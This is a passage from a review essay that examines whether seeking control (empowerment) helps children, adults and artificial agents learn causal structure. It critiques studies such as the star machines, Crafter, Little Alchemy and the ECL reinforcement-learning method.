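By the age of two, children can learn what causes an effect just by watching another person, and then produce the effect themselves. In *Learning about causes from people* (2012), Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik showed 24-month-olds a hand pushing a toy car against two blocks. A light came on each time the car hit block A, but never when it hit block B. When asked to make the light come on, the toddlers pushed the car against A.

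The result changed when the car moved by itself. The toddlers looked towards the light when the car reached A, which suggests that they had learned to expect it. Yet they didn't act on this expectation by pushing the car against A to turn on the light.

Simple imitation does not explain why the toddlers chose block A, since the hand had pushed the car against both blocks. But it might explain part of the difference between the two conditions, because a car that moves by itself gives a child no action to copy. Waismeyer et al. (2015) describe the effect as distant from the object, so the toddlers could not have relied on seeing one thing touch another.

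Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues report in *Mind the Gap* (2012) that toddlers also intervene when an adult describes an event in causal language. Toddlers may therefore need some sign that an event is causal, and a person's deliberate action may be one of several such signs.

Another possibility is that the toddlers suspected a hidden cause. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, a box with a button nearby lit up either spontaneously or just after an experimenter did something that could have turned it on. When the box lit up spontaneously, 13 of 16 toddlers went first to the button, compared with 6 of 16 when the experimenter's action could explain the light. A toddler who sees a car start by itself may likewise assume that something unseen moved it. That unseen thing might also have turned on the light, in which case pushing the car would do nothing.

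On the interventionist account, this caution would be reasonable, because a person's push is closer to a clean intervention than an unexplained movement is, and the unexplained movement may share a cause with the light. The experiment therefore supports Gopnik's premise that learners treat actions as special evidence about causes. It doesn't show that learners seek control, because the adults chose which actions the toddlers saw and told them what to achieve.

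### The star machines

Yiu and colleagues designed their own experiments to separate control from variety. In the first, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults saw three machines on a screen and heard that an elf boss wanted them to make stars. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. Dropping a medium star into a slot produced another star, whose size depended on the machine:

- The fixed machine always made the same size, whichever slot the star went into. It made large stars for 46 of the children and 60 of the adults, and medium stars for the rest.
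- The matching machine made a small star from the small slot, a medium star from the medium slot and a large star from the large slot.
- The random machine made stars of all three sizes, with no connection to the slot.

A narrator dropped three stars into each slot, 27 in total, and said whether each one grew, shrank or stayed the same. All the results stayed on the screen so that participants did not need to remember them. Nobody told the participants how the machines worked.

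Yiu and colleagues call the fixed machine "purely controllable" because its output is certain. In information theory, however, certainty is not control. If the action is the choice of slot and the outcome is the size of the star, the empowerment of each machine is as follows:

| Machine | Entropy of the star's size, in bits | Entropy once the slot is known, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
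| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching | log₂ 3, or 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Random | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

The random machine is like the dial that lands at random, and the fixed machine is like a dial that always lands in the same place. Empowerment therefore explains why someone might prefer the matching machine to the other two, but gives no reason to treat the other two differently.

### New sizes, new objects and brightness

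At the start of the test phase, every machine gained a new, extra-small slot. The experimenters asked participants to make an extra-small star, which none of the machines had yet produced. The correct choice was the new slot on the matching machine. Participants then had to make three large, three medium and three small hats, using any slot on any machine. Finally, they heard that the machines could also make light bulbs, and had to make a bright one and a dim one. The correct choices were the same for a bright bulb as for a large hat, and the same for a dim bulb as for a small hat.

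| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star | 46.25% | 80.83% | 33.3% |
| Nine hats | 56.26% | 86.85% | 22.2% on average |
| Bright bulb, fixed machine makes large stars | 71.74% | 76.67% | 41.7% |
| Bright bulb, fixed machine makes medium stars | 58.33% | 70% | 8.3% |
| Dim bulb | 48.10% | 68.91% | 16.7% |

The chance levels vary because the fixed machine was sometimes also a correct choice. For example, if it made large stars, all four of its slots would make a large hat, as would the large slot on the matching machine, so 5 of the 12 slots were correct.

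Yiu and colleagues calculated chance for the extra-small star from the three new slots alone, which assumes that everyone would at least choose a slot labelled with the right size. This is stricter than their other chance levels, which assume that a guesser would pick from all the slots. If the stricter standard is applied to the hats, a child who always matched the slot to the hat but chose the machine at random would be right 44% of the time. The children's 56% is still above this, but the margin is much smaller than it appears in the table.

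The results are good evidence of zero-shot transfer. Memorizing what each slot had produced would not have covered an extra-small slot, a hat or a light bulb, so participants must have used a more general rule, such as "a smaller slot gives less of whatever comes out". However, they may have known much of that rule already, because Yiu and colleagues chose an intuitive relation between slots and stars and used it in every test. The rule also needs only one causal arrow, so the task did not test whether participants can work out a structure like the wiring of the two lamps.

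Children chose the random machine for 22.64% of hats and adults for 7.78%. Both groups used the fixed machine more often. Yiu and colleagues report a preference for variety over control that was significant only in children, but their test statistics are negative, which indicates the opposite preference in both groups.

The task explains why people favoured the fixed machine. It was perfectly reliable for making one of the three hat sizes, while the random machine would make the right size only a third of the time. Someone with no interest in control for its own sake would make the same choice to complete the task.

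A defender of empowerment could count leaving the star alone as a further action. A fixed machine that makes large stars then gives a choice between medium and large, which is 1 bit, while one that makes medium stars still gives 0 bits. The random machine gives 0.47 bits, because a small or large star must have gone through the machine, but a medium star may not have. On this calculation, people who saw the fixed machine make large stars should prefer it to the random machine, and people who saw it make medium stars should prefer the random machine. The overall preferences combine both groups, so they don't test this prediction.

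### Work and play

At the end of the first study, Yiu and colleagues asked participants which machine they would keep if they had to "work to make new things", and which they would keep if they were getting more things to play with.

| Machine | Children, for work | Children, for play | Adults, for work | Adults, for play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 48.75% | 31.25% | 75% | 59.17% |
| Fixed | 31.25% | 33.75% | 18.33% | 20.83% |
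| Random | 20% | 35% | 6.67% | 20% |

The preprint states that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine for work, which is impossible if 75% chose the matching machine. Its test statistics imply that 90 of the 120 adults chose the matching machine, 22 the fixed one and 8 the random one. The correct figure is 6.67%, and the error is probably a misplaced decimal point. The percentages for the fixed machine and for the random machine in play can also be calculated from the published statistics.

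The children's choices for play fit least well with the claim that learners seek control. An intrinsic reward should matter most when nobody has set a task, yet 25 children chose the matching machine, 27 the fixed one and 28 the random one. The children favoured the matching machine for work, so they had evidently understood the machines. Adults preferred the matching machine for both, although more chose the random machine for play than for work.

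Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, but acknowledge that their choices may simply be noisier. Novelty would also give the random machine some appeal. Or children may want to gain control (empowerment gain) rather than keep it (empowerment). The participants had already seen and used all three machines, so even the matching machine offered little further control to discover, which would make the children's indifference less surprising. But in that case, the choices for work can't count as evidence of a desire for empowerment gain either.

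### Two features in one machine

In the second study, Yiu and colleagues tested whether people can tell which feature of an outcome they control. They gave 66 children aged five to ten and 60 adults two machines with three slots each. In the size machine, the slot determined a star's size, and the star's brightness varied at random. In the hue machine, the slot determined the star's brightness, and its size varied at random.

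This time the participants placed the stars themselves. They had 18 stars, placed them three at a time, and could put no more than three in any slot. There were six slots, so everyone had to put exactly three stars in each. Participants could choose the order, but not how much evidence they got about each machine.

To make an extra-large star, 45.5% of children and 63.33% of adults chose the new slot on the size machine. To make an extra-bright star, 42.4% of children and 70% of adults chose the new slot on the hue machine. Yiu and colleagues compare these results with a chance level of one in eight, because the two machines had eight slots in total. But only two of those slots were new. The first study calculated chance from the new slots alone. By that method, chance here is one half, and the children did not exceed it.

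Other results show more clearly that the children understood the machines. With hats and light bulbs, between 53% and 59% of children chose the correct slot, whereas guessing would be right one time in six. When asked which of two machines they would keep to make bigger things, 72.73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine. For brighter things, 71.21% of children and 88.33% of adults chose the hue machine. Guessing would give 50% on either question.

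Total empowerment does not explain these choices, because it is the same for both machines. Each machine produces nine combinations of size and brightness, and the slot determines one of the two features, which gives an empowerment of 1.58 bits. The machines differ only in how much control they give over a single feature. For size alone, the size machine offers 1.58 bits and the hue machine offers none. The experimenters' question told participants which feature mattered. The study therefore shows that children and adults can distinguish a feature they control from one that varies at random, and can use this knowledge to reach a goal.

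Yiu and colleagues conclude that people use empowerment gain to guide how they build causal models. Their experiments support the narrower claim that people recognise reliable control and use it sensibly. Participants in the first study watched a demonstration, and those in the second all received the same amount of evidence, so neither study could show whether a learner who wanted control more would collect better evidence or build a better model.

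### Choosing one's own experiments

*Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Dai and Gopnik, 2025) came closer to testing this by letting adults choose their own experiments. In the first of two studies, about 40 people had up to ten minutes to combine coloured objects in a virtual pot. Some combinations produced a new object according to a hidden rule, which participants had to discover. They then answered 12 questions about combinations they had not seen.

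Dai and Gopnik scored each possible combination for empowerment, information gain and entropy, which measured how evenly a person had spread their choices. All three scores helped predict which combinations people tried, but empowerment was the strongest predictor. It was also the only one that predicted how well people did on the questions. The odds of a correct answer were 1.41 times as high for someone whose average empowerment was one standard deviation above the mean. For a typical participant, this would raise the chance of a correct answer from about 75% to 81%.

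The evidence is modest, because adding all three scores improved the prediction of test performance only marginally (p = 0.084). The comparison with curiosity is also weaker than the term "information gain" suggests, because the study's formula gave credit for trying new combinations and did not measure how much a combination revealed about the rule.

In the second study, forty adults built objects by choosing features such as colour, shape and texture, and tested them on a detector. The detector responded 80% of the time if all the relevant features were correct, and 20% of the time otherwise. Each person played 18 games of 30 tests and then identified the features that mattered. Dai and Gopnik used a better measure of information gain than in the first study, calculating how much each test would reduce uncertainty about the possible rules. A one-standard-deviation increase in empowerment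 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.10, and the same increase in information gain multiplied them by 1.66. People who scored highly on both did better still, while entropy again made no difference.

These correlations fit Gopnik's claim, but they don't show whether seeking control improved learning or learning increased control. A person who has already found the relevant features can choose to make the detector respond 80% or 20% of the time, which amounts to 0.28 bits of control, while a person still varying irrelevant features has none. Good learners would therefore show higher empowerment in the later tests even if they had chosen every experiment to gain information. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could assign some people to seek control and others to seek information, give both groups the same number of tests, and compare what they learn.

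The participants also had extrinsic reasons to learn the rule, since the instructions told them to discover it and they could earn a bonus for doing well. Dai and Gopnik acknowledge this and recommend studying free play, with minimal instructions and no payment for performance.

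## Studies of people and agents exploring freely

Free play removes the instructions and payments that complicate Dai and Gopnik's results. Lidayan and colleagues gave 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 a game controller, a short video about the buttons, and up to 20 minutes to play the game Crafter. Nobody told the players what to aim for, and the screen showed no score. In Crafter, players move around a grid, find food and water, fight monsters and make tools from what they collect. For example, they can turn wood into a pickaxe and use it to mine coal. When a player's character dies, the player loses everything and starts again in a new world.

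The researchers kept their own list of achievements, such as collecting a drink or making a sword. They measured how many of these each player reached, how far the player got along the chain of prerequisites, and how much of the map the player visited.

They also trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps each. NovelD agents earned an intrinsic reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations, APT agents earned an entropy reward, and the third kind earned a task reward for each achievement. A fourth group acted at random.

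Adults beat both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on every score, although they averaged only about 2,700 actions. Children averaged about 1,300 and did about as well as the NovelD agents, while covering more of the map. The agents with the task reward matched adults on the average number of achievements per life, which was close to what their reward measured. People had the advantage of knowing what trees and axes are for. Over half the adults and three-quarters of the children had also played Minecraft, but this had little effect on their scores.

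### Three measures from one record

Lidayan and colleagues calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's recorded states and actions. They described each state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any recent rise in health, food, water or energy. They left out movement, so the measures cover only attempts to change something.

Entropy is higher when a player visits more states and spreads their time more evenly across them. Empowerment is the "experienced" version described earlier, summed over all the states in the player's record.

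Information gain depends on how often a player has tried each action in each state. Trying an action N times adds log(1 + N) in total, so the first attempt adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth only 0.10. The score for each life is the total added divided by the number of actions, and a player's overall score is the average across lives. This is really a measure of novelty, because the formula doesn't include what the action did, and a button that does nothing adds as much as one that opens a door.

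In their 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues reported that entropy and empowerment correlated significantly with people's achievement scores, but information gain did not. The version published in November 2026 reports significant correlations for all three measures in adults, but in children only for entropy and empowerment. These tests assessed whether the slopes differed from zero, not how steep they were. The result for information gain changed between versions although the players were the same, so it seems to depend on details of the analysis.

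Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children scored well on information gain by trying many actions that did nothing. Children may have had less idea than adults of what would work.

### How much the formulas explain

When empowerment is summed over states, the total rises almost automatically with progress. Suppose a player stands at a tree and collects nine pieces of wood. If the record treats each amount of wood as a separate state, the player has acted in nine states. In each one, the choice between waiting and collecting is worth 1 bit, so this choice alone adds 9 bits to the total, even though the player has learned only one thing about trees.

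The treatment of untried actions may strengthen this effect. Untried actions are treated as equally likely to lead to any state, so a state where the player has tried nothing scores zero. Once the player has tried one action there, the score rises because that action's single known result differs from the even spread assumed for the others. With 100 possible states, the formula taken literally gives that state 0.96 bits, even though the player has not shown that they can produce two different results.

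Many achievements also put something new in the player's inventory, which creates new states. Players who make progress or keep playing for longer will therefore tend to have higher total empowerment, whatever motivates them. Information gain has the opposite bias because it is an average per action, and repeated actions lower it. The measures might have correlated differently with progress even if players had no preference among novelty, variety and control.

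The same arithmetic could explain how the measures changed over time. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then flattened, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide early exploration and control may matter more later, but a player who found new states at a constant rate could produce both curves without any change of motive. Suppose the player spends equal time in each of n states and has 1 bit of empowerment in each. Entropy is then log₂ n and total empowerment is n, so going from 8 states to 16 adds 1 bit of entropy but 8 bits of empowerment.

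This would also explain why empowerment rose more steeply among players with high entropy. To separate a change of motive from the effect of adding up states, one could compare average empowerment per state, or check whether players choosing among equally novel actions picked those that led to more control.

### What the agents and the children's speech add

Lidayan and colleagues did not train an agent to seek empowerment because calculating it would have taken too much computing power. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether rewarding empowerment would make an agent explore more like a person. NovelD agents, which were not rewarded for control, reached higher empowerment than children, so an agent can reach high empowerment without being rewarded for it.

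The APT agents' results are a reason for caution about the measures. The agents were rewarded for entropy but ended up with less of it than the other trained agents, probably because they sought variety in the full description of the game, including details that the researchers' simplified states left out. People's goals may not match those states either. For example, someone who learned to lead monsters away from a safe place would gain a kind of control that the measure doesn't count, because it leaves out movement.

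Some players talked to themselves, and their remarks are more direct evidence of their motives. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who expressed goals in a larger share of their remarks reached more achievements per life (r = 0.80). The share of remarks that were questions showed no such relationship. However, the sample is tiny, and children who are keen to explore may talk more about their plans. Goals also need not be about control. For example, the researchers' language model classified "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die" as a goal.

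The study did not measure whether anyone had a causal model. After each death, players took what they had learned into a new world with a different layout, but the rules for making tools stayed the same, so a state-action mapping that chose the right action for each set of materials would have worked in every world. Changing one recipe and telling players about it would be a better test, because a player with a causal model could change plans before trying anything.

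### Little Alchemy

A much larger dataset gives better evidence that people consider what their actions will make possible later. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, and life and clay make a human. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. On average, people made 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements.

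Brändle and colleagues defined the empowerment of a combination as the number of elements that its product can help to make. The human element can lead to 83 others, while the alien element leads only to a UFO. This measure counts future options instead of expressing them in bits, but noise is not a problem because each pair of elements always gives the same result.

Players do not know the recipes, so the researchers had to approximate what people might expect. They trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and part of the recipe list, then had them predict the remaining recipes. For each move, they compared the chosen pair with a random pair the player could have tried. Empowerment helped predict the choice, with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements.

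Players' behaviour after a discovery supports the same conclusion. They were more likely to use a new element immediately if it could lead to many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such an element, whereas success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A combination that fails cannot empower anyone, so players who merely picked pairs they expected to work would also appear to seek empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues matched successful choices with successful alternatives and failures with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. In another analysis that controlled for expected success, it was 0.12. These figures come from different versions of the model, so they are not exactly comparable with 0.38, but they suggest that expected success accounts for much of the original effect.

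Players could also prefer elements with many uses because they want to complete the collection. Making a human early, for example, helps them reach that goal. The data show that players looked ahead, but not that they valued having options for its own sake.

### When the elements lose their meaning

Brändle and colleagues then ran two smaller versions of the game with identical recipes. Tiny Alchemy used familiar names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with nonsense words such as "Flut" and "Snay".

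| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for rarely used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The preference for empowering elements vanished when people could not tell what the elements were. This is good evidence that players relied on prior knowledge of the world, and applying everyday knowledge to a game is a kind of transfer. But here players used knowledge they already had to seek control. Gopnik makes the more contentious claim that seeking control produces the knowledge. Brändle and colleagues' model cannot be used to test this because its expectations stay the same throughout the game.

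Everyone started Tiny Pixels with no knowledge of its elements, which helps in testing learning, but the names were nonsense, so a player who knew that Flut and Snay combined could infer little about any other pair. The result shows that people do not pursue empowerment when they cannot predict it. It does not show what they would do in an unfamiliar world with regularities they could discover. Participants in both versions also earned money for new elements, unlike the online players.

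Children appear to rely on empowerment less than adults do. In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children playing Little Alchemy were less likely than adults to choose empowering combinations and more influenced by uncertainty. The difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment suggested that it came from differences in strategy rather than in beliefs about what the elements could do. This fits the star-machine results, in which adults preferred control even for play but children did not. These findings are a problem for Gopnik's claim, which is meant to explain how children learn so much about causes.

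### The blicket detector

The blicket detector, a standard task in research on children's causal learning, has a single hidden rule, whereas Little Alchemy has hundreds of separate recipes. The detector is a box that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on top of it. The rule can be disjunctive, meaning any one blicket turns on the light, or conjunctive, meaning two blickets are needed together.

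Suppose there are three objects, of which A and B are blickets, and the learner first tests each object alone. With the disjunctive rule, A and B each light the box and C doesn't, so three tests are enough to identify the rule and the blickets. With the conjunctive rule, no object lights the box alone. If the learner then tries A with B, the box lights, but C might also be a blicket. Trying A with C rules this out, so the learner needs five tests.

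Knowing which kind of rule applies is useful in itself. A learner who discovers that several boxes need two blickets can expect the next box to need two as well, even if the objects are new. Psychologists call such a general belief an overhypothesis, and it is a good candidate for transferable knowledge.

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning causal overhypotheses through exploration in children and computational models*, had children and algorithms explore a virtual detector. The children explored very differently from an algorithm that chose the most informative tests. This is evidence that information gain does not fully explain how children explore, but it is not evidence for empowerment, because children could depart from the most informative tests for many reasons.

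Control over the light gives a learner little reason to discover the rule. Putting all three objects on the box turns the light on, and removing them turns it off. This gives the learner 1 bit of empowerment under either rule, the most that a single light allows, so someone who wanted only to control the light could stop there. To explain further testing, one would have to assume that the learner also wants information or control over something else, such as future boxes where not all the objects are available.

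Choosing the tests seems to help. Earlier experiments had found that adults are poor at recognising conjunctive rules, but most showed people a limited set of demonstrations. Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, reports that adults did substantially better when they could run their own tests, although conjunctive rules still took more tests than disjunctive ones. The improvement could come from choosing the evidence or from having more of it. Showing a second group the tests that the first group chose would distinguish these explanations.

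### Simulated experimenters with different motives

None of these studies assigns learners a motive and then checks their causal models, which is easier to do with simulated agents. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) did so in *What Is Worth Representing?*, after studying people in the same kind of task. Seventy participants investigated flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affected one another. At each step, they chose to see results in coarse, medium or fine detail, then set one property of one flask. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants later drew the causal graph and used it to reach goals, such as bringing a flask to a certain weight.

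Empowerment, in the usual sense of control over the environment, best predicted which property people changed. A new quantity that Dai and colleagues call representational empowerment best predicted the level of detail. It measures how many different models an agent can reliably reach by editing the one it has. Two models count as different only if they allow the agent to achieve different goals.

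People chose medium detail most often, 43% of the time, and those who chose it more often reached slightly more goals (r = 0.24). As in Dai and Gopnik's experiments, the evidence is correlational and participants had a goal.

In the simulations, every agent had 1,000 interventions per task and used Bayesian inference to learn the graph. The agents differed only in how they chose the level of detail and the intervention. Dai and colleagues scored the graphs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported arrows that were real with the share of real arrows that the agent reported. These are some of the results on held-out tasks when medium detail was best:

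| Level of detail chosen for | Intervention chosen for | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Empowerment | 0.703 |
| Representational empowerment | Information gain | 0.596 |
| Representational empowerment | Nothing (random) | 0.507 |
| Information gain | Empowerment | 0.425 |
| Nothing (random) | Empowerment | 0.376 |
| Nothing (random) | Nothing (random) | 0.365 |
| Empowerment | Empowerment | 0.120 |

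The top three rows are the most direct support so far for the claim that seeking control improves causal learning. Among agents with the same number of interventions and the same way of choosing the level of detail, those that chose interventions for empowerment recovered the graph best, ahead of even those that sought information. When the level of detail was random, however, empowerment was hardly better than chance.

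The agent that used empowerment for both choices did far worse than one that acted at random. Its control score rose with the number of values it could distinguish, so it favoured fine detail even when readings at a medium level of detail were more reliable. An agent that pursues apparent control can therefore end up with a poor causal model.

Representational empowerment depends on goals, so the best agent was guided by more than a desire for control. Every agent also had a built-in Bayesian method that produced its causal graph, so the choice of interventions affected how accurate the graph was, but not whether the agent had one.

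The held-out scores only partly measure transfer. In each task, the agent saw four to seven variables from the same set of ten. About half of those it saw had carried over from the previous task, and it could experiment again. A high score could therefore come from remembering causal arrows from earlier tasks or from finding new ones quickly.

Dai and colleagues tested transfer more directly in two kinds of grid-world game, where a language model proposed rules and the system kept those that made new goals achievable. The system succeeded on 47% of held-out levels in one game and 48% in the other, while a version that kept every reliable rule succeeded on 3% and 6%. This comparison isolates the value of choosing which rules to remember and does not test how to explore. Success also depended on the practice goals used to test the rules. It fell below 15% when a held-out level required placing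 objects next to each other, because none of the practice goals had involved a relation between two objects.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) also found a benefit from combining motives. It compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment in two model-based agents, one using states defined by the researchers and the other learning its own world model. With predefined states, curiosity and empowerment led to different patterns of exploration, and pursuing both worked better than pursuing either alone. With a learned model, exploration changed what the agent could represent, and those representations changed how it explored. Exploring better and learning a better causal model are different, but the second agent shows why they are hard to study separately. An agent that estimates its control from a world model will seek different things as the model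 improves.

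## Agents that use empowerment to find causal structure

Several research groups have built agents in which a causal model and a drive for control are meant to improve each other. The agent uses its current causal model to work out what it can control, explores on that basis, and revises the model with the new data. This is nearly a direct test of Gopnik's thesis in machines, provided that the drive for control is what improves the model.

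### Two forerunners

Causal curiosity, a 2021 method by Sontakke and colleagues, makes a robot look for experiments that isolate one hidden property of its surroundings. The robot repeats a sequence of actions with many different blocks and earns a high reward if the results fall into two distinct groups. Lifting, for instance, separates heavy blocks from light ones. The robot learns about a cause, but it receives no reward for control.

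Causal influence detection, by Seitzer and colleagues, measures whether a robot can affect a particular object at a particular moment. It uses the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next state, which is much like empowerment over a single object but without the search for the best distribution of actions. The value is near zero while a block is out of reach and rises as the arm approaches. The method detects when the causal link from action to object is active, but it does not detect causal links between objects.

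### Learning a mask

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, tried to learn the whole causal graph. They propose that causal knowledge and control improve each other. This is nearly Gopnik's thesis, although they do not cite her. Their method, Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), has three stages.

In the first stage, the agent collects data and trains a dense model, a neural network that predicts the next value of each variable from all the current variables and the action. It then learns a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that records which variables affect which. The masked model predicts each variable using only the inputs marked with a one. The agent also learns to predict task rewards from the variables the mask keeps.

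ECL can learn the mask with any of several existing causal-discovery methods. One, taken from a system called CDL, leaves out one input at a time and deletes that input's arrow if the predictions get no worse. Another, similar to the method used in a system called REG, penalises every arrow and keeps only those that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

In the locked room, the lamp lit up whenever the agent held the key, but only the key opened the door. These methods can reliably identify the key as the cause only if the lamp sometimes fails to match it. Suppose the two differ on 2% of attempts, and the agent tries the lock equally often with and without the key. Leaving out the key then loses 0.14 bits of information per prediction, while leaving out the lamp loses none, so the first method keeps the arrow from the key. If the lamp and key always matched, leaving out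 either one would lose nothing, and the first method would delete both arrows. The second method would keep one arrow, but it might be the one from the lamp.

The second stage is supposed to supply better data. The agent trains an exploration policy, collects data with it, updates the mask, and repeats, while the dense model stays fixed. The stated objective of the exploration policy is to maximise

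E(s | M) − E(s)

where E(s | M) is the agent's empowerment according to the masked model and E(s) is its empowerment according to the dense model.

In the third stage, the agent learns tasks by planning with the masked model. It receives the task reward plus a curiosity reward, which is high where the masked model predicts the outcome worse than the dense model does. This encourages the agent to visit places where the mask may have left out something important.

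Much of the agent's causal knowledge is built into its design. Cao and colleagues assume that the agent sees every relevant variable and that causes always precede their effects by one time step. The order in time therefore determines the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, and the agent only has to find out which arrows exist. It does this with a causal-discovery method, so the graph does not come from the drive for control alone.

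### What the explorer seeks

The difference in empowerment between two models does not itself measure control. If both models predict a light switch perfectly, each gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment there, so the difference is zero even though the agent controls the switch.

In practice, ECL departs further from empowerment. Cao and colleagues rewrite the difference as a sum of two terms. The first compares how varied the two models' predictions of the next state are, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much those predictions differ. They then drop the first term "for simplicity", so the explorer seeks situations where the models' predictions differ.

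This can reverse the explorer's preferences. In the two rooms, pushing the same lever up turns the light on 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. Suppose that pushing it down does the opposite, and that the mask wrongly leaves out which room the agent is in. After equal experience of both rooms, the masked model predicts that the light will come on half the time whatever the agent does.

| In either room | Value, in bits |
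|---|---|
| Empowerment according to the masked model | 0 |
| Empowerment according to the dense model | 0.53 |
| Difference that ECL is supposed to maximise | −0.53 |
| Disagreement that ECL actually maximises | 0.74 |

An agent that maximised the difference would have a reason to avoid the levers. The actual explorer has a reason to keep pulling them, which is better for the mask because the new data could restore the missing arrow. But its motive is closer to curiosity than to wanting control. The example also shows that the rewriting is not exact. If the agent pushes up and down equally often, the part that Cao and colleagues drop is zero here, so the last two rows should have been equal.

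Disagreement between the models also fails to reveal some mistakes. If the lamp had always been lit exactly when the agent held the key, and the mask had kept the lamp, both models would fit everything the agent had seen. The explorer would have no particular reason to run the test it needs, which is to try the lock with the lamp lit and no key in hand.

ECL even collects its first-stage data with CDL's exploration policy, which seeks disagreement between a dense and a causal model. Comparing ECL with CDL therefore tests the value of another round of exploration and mask learning, with a similar motive, more than it tests empowerment against curiosity.

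Cao and colleagues tried a version of ECL that simply maximises empowerment under the masked model. On three image-based tasks it learned well, though not as well as the standard version. They compared only task rewards, so the result does not show which version would find a more accurate graph.

### Accuracy on known graphs

The clearest tests use a simulated chemistry set in which changing one object's colour can change the colours of others. There are ten objects, and a hidden graph determines which affect which. In the chain, each object affects the next. In the collider, several objects affect the same one. The "full" graph has many more arrows and is the hardest. Cao and colleagues ran each experiment with four random seeds and obtained these F1 scores:

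| Method | Chain | Collider | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| ECL with CDL's discovery method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| REG | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| ECL with a penalty on arrows | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GRADER | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

On the full graph, ECL improved on CDL by finding 97% of the real arrows instead of 92%, and on REG mostly by finding 90% instead of 79%. Both gains are modest, and each is slightly smaller than the gap between CDL and REG, which exists before ECL adds any exploration. GRADER, another causal method with no empowerment stage, did best on the full graph but worse than ECL on the two easier ones.

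Extra training may explain part of the improvement over CDL. On the full graph, ECL's predictions were most accurate after 600,000 training steps, while CDL trained for 500,000. At 500,000 steps, the two predicted about equally well. On the easier graphs, ECL's accuracy peaked sooner, after 300,000 steps for the chain and 150,000 for the collider.

ECL also recovered the graph perfectly in a grid world where five objects of different weights can push one another. It matched about 90% of the true graph in a robot-arm simulation. The variables there include the positions of the gripper, several objects and some irrelevant markers.

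All these graphs are small, and the designers supplied the variables, which no one does for an infant watching a mobile. Even in the three image-based environments, ECL is given its variables, because an encoder from an earlier method, IFactor, extracts them from the images before ECL infers the causal links among them.

### Unseen positions and new tasks

Cao and colleagues tested transfer by moving the chemical objects, and the markers on the robot's table, to positions absent from the training data. They measured how accurately each model predicted the next state over 5,000 transitions. ECL was about as accurate as it had been with familiar positions, and more accurate than CDL and REG. Dense models had matched ECL on familiar positions in the simpler environments but generalised less well.

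This is a limited kind of zero-shot transfer. An object's position has no effect on its colour, so a model can do well on the test by ignoring irrelevant variables. In the locked room, a model could pass the equivalent test by ignoring the colour of the walls and still fail when the door moved. Cao and colleagues leave environments with changing rules to future work.

The agents also learned seven tasks, such as matching a set of colours or stacking blocks with the robot arm. The version of ECL that used CDL's discovery method earned the most reward in all three environments, but this advantage depended on the curiosity reward in the third stage. When Cao and colleagues set the weight of that reward to zero, ECL earned about as much as CDL, so the second stage, where empowerment is supposed to matter, did little by itself to improve performance. A weight of 1 worked best, and much higher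 weights made learning unstable.

In another ablation, the agent learned the model and the task in a single stage, which lowered rewards and made training less stable. A third replaced the curiosity reward with a "causality" reward and also did worse. But the paper prints the same formula for both rewards, so it is unclear what changed.

One of the image-based tasks shows why an agent may need more than a reward for control. The agent has to balance a pole on a cart while ignoring a second cart, which it cannot move, and a green light, which it can control but which does not affect the task. ECL learned to balance the pole faster than IFactor did, and was not distracted by the second cart or the light. A reward for control gives the agent a reason to ignore the second cart but not the light, which only the task reward makes irrelevant.

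*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, from several of the same researchers, reports better results than existing methods on 39 robot-control tasks. This is wider evidence that a causal mask and an empowerment objective can be useful together, but an agent can earn more reward without learning a more accurate causal graph.

### Which concepts to keep

Before an agent can learn which variables affect which, it needs to decide what the variables are. Dai and colleagues designed representational empowerment for this problem. As a formula, it is

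R(z) = max over p(u) of I(U; Z′ | z)

Here z is the agent's current model and a library of concepts kept from earlier tasks. U is a sequence of edits, such as adding, removing or refining a concept, and Z′ is the resulting model and library. For testing, Dai and colleagues replace Z′ with the list of goals that the resulting model can achieve.

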